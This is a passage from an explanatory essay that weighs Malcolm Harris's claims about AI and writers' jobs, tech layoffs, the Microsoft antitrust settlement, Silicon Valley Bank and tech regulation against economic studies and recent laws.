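Levy's column also quotes a line from *Palo Alto* in which Harris denies that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, is emerging. This differs from his claim to Chen, because a program could replace a copywriter without being close to superintelligent. In a hostile New York Times review, which 48 Hills' *The ugly side of Silicon Valley* (2023) quotes, the critic Gary Kamiya wrote that Harris sees capitalism itself as an amoral "superintelligence". That description is unkind but fairly accurate, since Harris believes impersonal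 forces make history.

### Will skilled writers gain?

The writers Harris quoted expected that if companies let a machine do their writing, fewer people would learn to write well, and those who still could would charge what they liked. Harris had given a good reason to doubt this earlier in the same conversation, when he told Chen about an essay he wrote around 2010 for the literary magazine n+1, arguing that student debt was a trap. The usual advice was to borrow for college because graduates earn more, but as the number of graduates grows, the price of educated labor should fall. A chatbot adds to the supply of passable prose much faster than any university, so the same reasoning suggests that writers will earn less.

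AI affected freelancers first. In *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (2024), Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou studied freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace. After ChatGPT came out, freelancers in writing and similar occupations got about 2% fewer jobs a month than those in less affected occupations, and their earnings fell by about 5%. These losses are small, but the study weakens the writers' theory because it found that a strong record gave no protection and that the best freelancers may even have lost more than the rest.

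People in regular jobs did better. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations, including journalism, and matched their answers to official records of pay and hours. They found no significant effect on either through 2024, so there was no sign of a collapse, or of a premium for good prose. According to Platformer's *An economist's case against the AI jobs-pocalypse*, Google's James Manyika said that a task is much easier to automate than a job. This may help explain the result, since a freelancer often sells a single task, such as a product description, while a staff journalist also has to find sources and get them to talk.

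Writers had grown more pessimistic by September 2025, when n+1 published an editorial on the subject. RealClearBooks' repost, *Large Language Muddle* (2025), lists copywriters, translators and illustrators among the people AI threatens with mass unemployment. The editorial presents this as a warning and gives no figures.

Hollywood screenwriters have done the most to protect themselves from AI, and scarcity played little part. The Writers Guild of America went on strike for nearly five months in 2023, and its new contract barred studios from making writers use AI and from counting AI output as a writer's work when deciding credits and pay. This outcome fits Harris's views on labor better than the theory of the writers he quoted. Their theory may still prove right in the long run, since Asimov's characters forgot arithmetic over many generations and ChatGPT is only four years old.

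### Layoffs and the missing union

Harris thinks people who worry about their phones are often worrying about the wrong thing. He told For The Wild that almost everyone relates to capitalism mainly by being exploited through their labor, which the system forces them to sell for less than it is worth. In his view, being unable to stop looking at a phone does not mean you "work for Mark Zuckerberg". He added that writing books is a kind of work older than capitalism and that he felt privileged to do it. This may be why he was calmer about ChatGPT than Chen's sister, who writes for an employer.

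He applied the same view to the technology industry's layoffs. In January 2023, Microsoft announced that it would cut 10,000 jobs, then five days later announced a new multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI. Harris told The Stranger that investors like technology companies partly because they employ few people for their size, and that these companies succeed insofar as they can "reduce their promises to their employees". He said Microsoft could dismiss its programmers without negotiating because they had no union.

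A union could not have forbidden the cuts, because American labor law generally lets a company reduce its staff. But a unionized company has to bargain over the effects, such as severance pay. Harris is right that Microsoft's programmers had no such bargaining power, and he blames the industry's history for this rather than the programmers.

Sheets (2023), in *Abolish Palo Alto*, asked Harris what today's workers could learn from earlier struggles. He told her that assembly line workers at Atari, the video game company, twice tried to unionize, and each time the company shut the factory and moved it abroad. A third group expected the same and called off its union election. When Indigenous activists marched on the headquarters of the chip company Fairchild to support Navajo workers at its plant on their reservation, they found police snipers on the roof. Harris insisted that these organizers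 were not stupid or cowardly but faced "a really tough historical situation". Programmers now face something similar, because a company can give part of their work to an AI agent without opening a factory.

Harris didn't expect the 2023 layoffs to do lasting damage. He told The Stranger that the people Microsoft let go would find jobs, and that the national unemployment rate would not move. He dismissed talk that the great years of technology employment were over, because the industry had gone up and down for close to a century. He considered Lockheed's layoffs in the 1970s, after the moon landings, a much bigger wave.

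He was right about the unemployment rate, which stayed below 4% throughout 2023. The rest is less certain. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, uses records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. The number of software developers aged 22 to 25 fell by nearly a fifth between late 2022 and July 2025, while employment held up among older developers. Pay changed much less than hiring did. The drop may have causes other than AI, since ordinary slumps also tend to hit young workers first and rising interest rates were squeezing technology companies at the time. But the researchers found a similar pattern in other jobs that AI can do, and it remained after they accounted for problems at particular companies.

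The Danish survey also covered software developers and found no significant change in their pay or hours. But its figures stop in 2024, before agents that can write whole programs came into wide use. Microsoft's later layoffs don't look like the old cycle. Lockheed shed workers when the government ordered less from it, whereas Microsoft cut some 15,000 more jobs in 2025 while its profits were growing and it was spending tens of billions of dollars on data centers.

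The programmers may still find work. Kathryn Anne Edwards, the labor economist in Platformer's interview, doubts that AI will create a class of permanently idle Americans, though she thinks the government should repair the safety net anyway. Harris made a narrower claim, that he expected technology jobs themselves to come back. They may, but companies whose agents can already do a good part of the work would need fewer beginners in the next boom than they did in the last.

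### What he has said since

Harris has made no known later statement about whether AI is useful. He does not address the question in his March 2025 interview with Drilled or in his talk at a Baltimore bookstore that April, which The Real News Network recorded. The notes to The Dig's *What's Left w/ Malcolm Harris* (2025), a podcast of nearly two hours, do not mention AI, though he may have discussed it in the recording.

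In Baltimore he explained why he avoids such subjects. When an audience member asked what he wished he could have added to his new book, he recalled people asking whether he regretted leaving crypto out of *Palo Alto*. He didn't, because he tries to write about longer cycles and thinks we give things too much importance simply because they are happening in front of us.

Yet crypto comes up as an employer in both of those 2025 conversations. Harris complained that construction unions were lobbying for gas-powered bitcoin mines, the computer warehouses that produce the currency, because their members needed the work. By then he took seriously the effects a technology he thought worthless could have on workers and the climate. He had not done the same for AI when Chen brought up his sister's job.

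## Did he think technology companies could be regulated?

Harris believed society could take charge of technology, but he didn't expect regulators to do it. He thought government and technology companies in the United States were usually on the same side. He didn't discuss any AI law or regulator in the printed interviews and transcripts from 2023, not even in his argument about AI with Chen.

### The Ashcroft bargain

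Harris's main example is John Ashcroft, George W. Bush's attorney general from 2001. Ashcroft was a Christian conservative whom liberals came to hate for his attacks on privacy, but Harris told The New Republic's podcast that the technology industry loved him. Harris said the two sides made a deal. Ashcroft would drop the government's antitrust suit against Microsoft, and internet companies could set their own terms as long as users clicked an "I accept" button. The companies would then sell the government information that privacy law kept it from collecting itself, so the government was in effect "just another client".

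On Democracy Now!, Harris said that the first thing Ashcroft did was drop the suit. He added that Ashcroft prosecuted individual file sharers. As a result, Harris said, a person who posts the wrong thing may face an FBI raid, while the big companies are "insulated even from monopoly questions".

Ashcroft's Justice Department settled the Microsoft suit rather than dropping it. The department had sued in May 1998, and in June 2001 an appeals court upheld the core of its case, that Microsoft had illegally protected the Windows monopoly by shutting out rival software. The same court threw out a trial judge's order to split the company in two. The Department of Justice (2001) announced the settlement that November, nine months after Ashcroft took office. The settlement barred Microsoft from punishing computer makers for supporting rival programs and required it to disclose the technical details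 those programs needed to work with Windows. Three independent experts would work full-time at the company, with access to its books and source code. The terms were to last five years, or seven if Microsoft kept breaking them.

James, the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, testified to senators in *The Microsoft Settlement* (2001) that nine states had joined the deal. Others held out for tougher terms. A court approved the settlement a year later, and Attorney General Ashcroft welcomed the decision (Department of Justice, *Attorney General Ashcroft Statement on the U.S. v. Microsoft Court Decision*, 2002).

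Harris would have had a decent case if he had said only that Ashcroft let Microsoft off lightly. The Clinton administration had wanted to break the company up, and PBS (2001) reported that Bush's officials gave up that threat before they began negotiating. In the Los Angeles Times' *Justice Department Drops Effort to Split Up Microsoft*, the analyst Rob Enderle said that prosecutors could have used the threat in talks even though it was weak. They would have struggled to win a breakup after the appeals court's ruling, so it's hard to know how much they lost by dropping the threat.

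Harris is partly right about the rest of the bargain. By 1996, well before Ashcroft took office, courts were already enforcing terms that people accepted on a screen. The main privacy regulator was the Federal Trade Commission, not Ashcroft's department, though in October 2001 its new chairman did abandon the commission's call for an online privacy law. Harris is right that the government buys personal data. American intelligence officials confirmed this in a report released in June 2023, although the sellers are often data brokers rather than internet providers. He doesn't show in these interviews that anyone traded one of these things for another. The Microsoft settlement concerned software competition, not users' data.

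His remark about monopoly was out of date when he made it. The Justice Department had been suing Google since 2020, and in August 2024 a judge ruled that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search. But in September 2025 the same judge refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser and instead ordered it to share some data with competitors. The Microsoft case ended in roughly the same way, with the company required to change its illegal conduct but not to split up.

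Harris also told Democracy Now! a story that counts against his pessimism. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Larry Ellison of the software company Oracle offered to create a national identity card program with a central database. Ellison was one of the richest men in the industry, and the government was eager for what he was selling. He won support from Democrats and came close to succeeding, Harris said, before an alliance of left-wingers and right-wing libertarians defeated him through ordinary politics. Harris called this the last moment of its kind.

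### The bank rescue

Harris told Hager that the rescue of Silicon Valley Bank, which held the money of many start-ups, showed a cooperative relationship. He was referring to Silicon Valley's relationship with Wall Street as much as with the government. He thought people exaggerated the rivalry between East Coast and West Coast money.

In a fuller explanation of the bank's failure, he told WNYC Studios that the world has too much money and that Silicon Valley's job is to absorb it by telling an exciting story about the future. The bank had too many deposits and not enough places to put them. He thought the industry was "running out of stories to tell" and had turned to implausible ones, such as colonizing Mars and artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can). He expected the richest firms to use the crisis to consolidate.

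This fairly describes part of what happened. The bank's deposits had roughly tripled during the pandemic boom, and it put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. Regulators then saved the start-ups by guaranteeing all the deposited money, most of which was above the $250,000 insurance limit, but they let the bank's shareholders lose their investment. Some consolidation also followed when JPMorgan Chase, already the country's largest bank, bought the failing First Republic in May 2023.

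Harris missed the evidence that would have helped his argument most. In April 2023 Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, published a review of Silicon Valley Bank's failure. He blamed the bank's managers first, but also criticized his own supervisors and the looser rules that followed a 2018 law. The bank's chief executive had lobbied for looser rules, so this is a clear case of a Silicon Valley firm helping to weaken its own regulation, though it's also a reason to think stricter regulation would have worked.

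### Community control of technology

The interviewer for Mental Hellth asked Harris whether people were wrong to blame social media for children's poor mental health. Harris thought the evidence was weak, and suggested that a general disregard for people's welfare could be both making children depressed and wasting their time on their phones. He found it funny that those who blame social media rarely want to shut the companies down, and asked why they wouldn't want a ban if they really believed it was a health emergency.

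The interviewer compared this to banning factories during the industrial revolution. Harris agreed that controlling private firms in that way is "not understood as something we can do right now". He found this "learned helplessness" more depressing than the phones.

His conclusion about the critics doesn't follow. Many people who know that cigarettes cause cancer support taxes and age limits without wanting to abolish tobacco companies, and this doesn't suggest that they doubt the link to cancer. But his larger complaint was about what people think is possible, and he looked to the 1960s and 1970s for an alternative.

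Protesters who occupied a computer lab at Stanford called for "people's community control of modern technology", and Harris says the Black Panthers then added the demand to their ten-point program. He takes this to mean that people should decide what technology is for, both in their communities and nationally, and that they can seize the systems and run them for human wellbeing. On For The Wild, he advised listeners to get a virtual private network, which hides their browsing from their internet provider. But he thought it was more important to learn how a system works so that people can act against it together, as antiwar students did when they found out what their universities' computers were doing for the Vietnam War.

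The dates fit his account. Students occupied Stanford's computer center in February 1971, and the phrase appears in the March 1972 version of the Panthers' program. But Panthers co-founder Huey Newton had been calling for communities to share the world's technology since 1970, so the party may not have gotten the idea from Stanford.

Neither group worked out how community control of technology would operate. The Panthers were far more definite about the police. In 1971 they and their allies put a plan on the ballot in Berkeley for separate police departments under elected local councils, but voters rejected it. No one drew up a similar plan for computers, and Harris doesn't either. Community control would be especially hard to arrange for a chatbot, because its users live all over the world and would disagree about what it should do.

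Campaigns against data centers are the closest thing to regulation today. *The Data Center Revolt* (Flanders, 2026) describes residents across the United States telling politicians to slow or stop construction. The country has about 5,400 data centers, and Flanders cites a forecast of almost 50% more by 2030. The writer Astra Taylor told The New Republic, in a discussion of this opposition, that you "cannot separate the technology from the economics", which is close to Harris's position. Campaigners often rely on zoning, which can keep a data center out of their town, but the company may build it in the next one, and zoning gives them no say in what the AI does.

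### Giving the land back

Harris's most specific proposal is that Stanford return land to the Muwekma Ohlone. He told For The Wild that this would be unusually simple, because the Stanfords' founding gift forbade the university to sell its land and the university still has about 8,000 acres. Stanford has given up land before, for a veterans' hospital. It also accepts the tribe's ancestral claim, and returned human remains to the tribe even though the federal government doesn't recognize it. On Democracy Now! Harris said that the tribe had 614 members and that Stanford supported its campaign for federal recognition.

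Harris thought returning land would do more good than another expensive school of climate studies. As far as he knew in 2023, Stanford was not discussing a land return with the tribe.

Giving the land to the Muwekma may be less simple than Harris suggests. A rule against selling land could also make it hard to give away, and the veterans' hospital belonged to the federal government, which can force owners to sell. The Muwekma have no such power.

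Harris also meant the proposal as a test. He called it "the smallest reasonable step" the system could take toward dealing with the damage it has done. If people treat even this as ridiculous, he said, then negotiating and persuading won't work, and it's important to know that before deciding what to do next.

A refusal by Stanford alone would be weak evidence for such a broad conclusion, since the university could refuse for its own reasons and other owners have agreed. In 2025 the Yurok Tribe in northern California completed the recovery of about 47,000 acres, nearly six times the size of Stanford's campus. Harris could answer that a conservation group had bought that land from a timber company for $56 million, so the owner didn't give anything up. He had told Hager that coordinated action is difficult under capitalism unless it improves profits. But the Yurok still got the land back, and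 Harris's test doesn't account for returning land through a purchase.

### Levy's objection and the new laws

Steven Levy objected in his WIRED column that Harris offers no workable remedy, and argued that we should constrain capitalism instead. Levy is right about the remedies, because returning Stanford's land would not change how Google or OpenAI behaves, and community control is still a slogan. But constraint only works if governments are willing to impose it, and Harris doubted that they were.

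Governments have regulated some technology companies. Since December 10, 2025, Australia has required the big social media platforms to keep children under 16 from having accounts, with fines of up to A$49.5 million for companies that don't take reasonable steps. The government said in January 2026 that platforms had removed about 4.7 million accounts. Children can get around age checks, and the law may not improve their mental health, particularly if Harris is right about the causes. But the law does show that people who blamed social media were prepared to act on that belief.

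The European Union's ban on "nudification" apps, which use AI to make fake nude pictures of real people, took effect on December 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*. The ban affects well-known companies as well as obscure ones, because Elon Musk's chatbot Grok had produced sexualized images of real people in large numbers the previous winter. But the amendment that introduced the ban also postponed the EU's rules for high-risk AI systems until December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The postponed rules would cost companies more than the ban, which covers apps that hardly anyone would defend in public.

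The United States looks more like the country Harris described. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* recounts how Congress declined to impose a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, and how President Trump then tried to block state regulation himself with an executive order in December 2025. By March 2026, with elections coming and voters unhappy about the technology industry, he was accepting some regulation. Trump's use of federal power to protect companies from state law fits Harris's account well, but his retreat doesn't, because voters pushed him into it.

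These laws show that governments can tell technology companies what to do, but they don't change who owns the companies. Instagram's owners still decide how it works for a 17-year-old, and AI companies still choose what to build next. Harris considers ownership the main issue because owners can spend their profits on getting the rules changed, as Silicon Valley Bank's chief executive tried to do. Ownership matters much less to a 14-year-old whose classmates can no longer use an app to undress her in a photograph.

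### State action in *What's Left*

By 2025 Harris had more to say about what governments could do, although his subject was now the climate. He told an audience in Baltimore, in the talk that The Real News Network recorded, that he had first planned to argue that the climate crisis means everyone has to be a communist. He gave this up partly because "it turns out it's not true". *What's Left* sets out three strategies instead:

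- **Marketcraft**, a term he takes from the political scientist Steven Vogel, means using laws and subsidies to make markets produce what society needs. Harris thinks China does this much better than the United States.
- **Public power** means that the state does the work itself. His model is the Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal agency that built dams and brought electricity to parts of the South in the 1930s because private companies hadn't found it worth their while.
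- **Communism** means organizing production around what people need rather than what they can pay for.

He wanted the three groups to work together, but excluded anyone who didn't accept that the right to plan society belongs to society as a whole rather than to the few people who control investment. He thought the Biden administration had relied too much on marketcraft. When companies wouldn't do something, such as rebuild the electrical grid, the administration had no public body ready to do it instead.

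Harris remained doubtful about regulation. In 2019, while he was consulting for Shell, an analyst there told him that when the company gives up oil wells to meet its climate goals, it sells them to shadier operators who keep pumping. Harris said this didn't sound like much of a plan for society, and the analyst replied, "we don't plan to lose money". Harris told Drilled that state regulations won't stop people from using something so valuable, and compared trying to regulate it to the war on drugs.

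The comparison is too gloomy, since governments have got rid of some valuable products. Leaded gasoline was cheap and useful, but in 2021 Algeria became the last country to stop selling it for cars. It helped that drivers could switch to unleaded. It is much harder to enforce a rule against a product that has no good substitute, and oil still has none for many purposes.

Harris also returned to community control in a more practical form, proposing "disaster councils" in which neighbors would prepare for floods and fires without waiting for a state that he called "unable to and unwilling to" protect them. Pharmacists, for example, would know in advance who needed heart pills and how to deliver them. This proposal specifies who would do the work and what they would do, which his talk of controlling technology did not.

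So his view changed. In 2023 he talked about seizing technology and said little about what a government might do with it. Two years later he took both regulation and public ownership seriously, though he told Drilled that he still wanted to abolish capitalism. He has not applied the three strategies to technology companies. Europe's nudification ban would count as marketcraft. A small example of public power is Apertus, a language model that Swiss public universities trained on a publicly owned supercomputer and released in September 2025. It is far weaker than the best commercial models, which cost much more to build.
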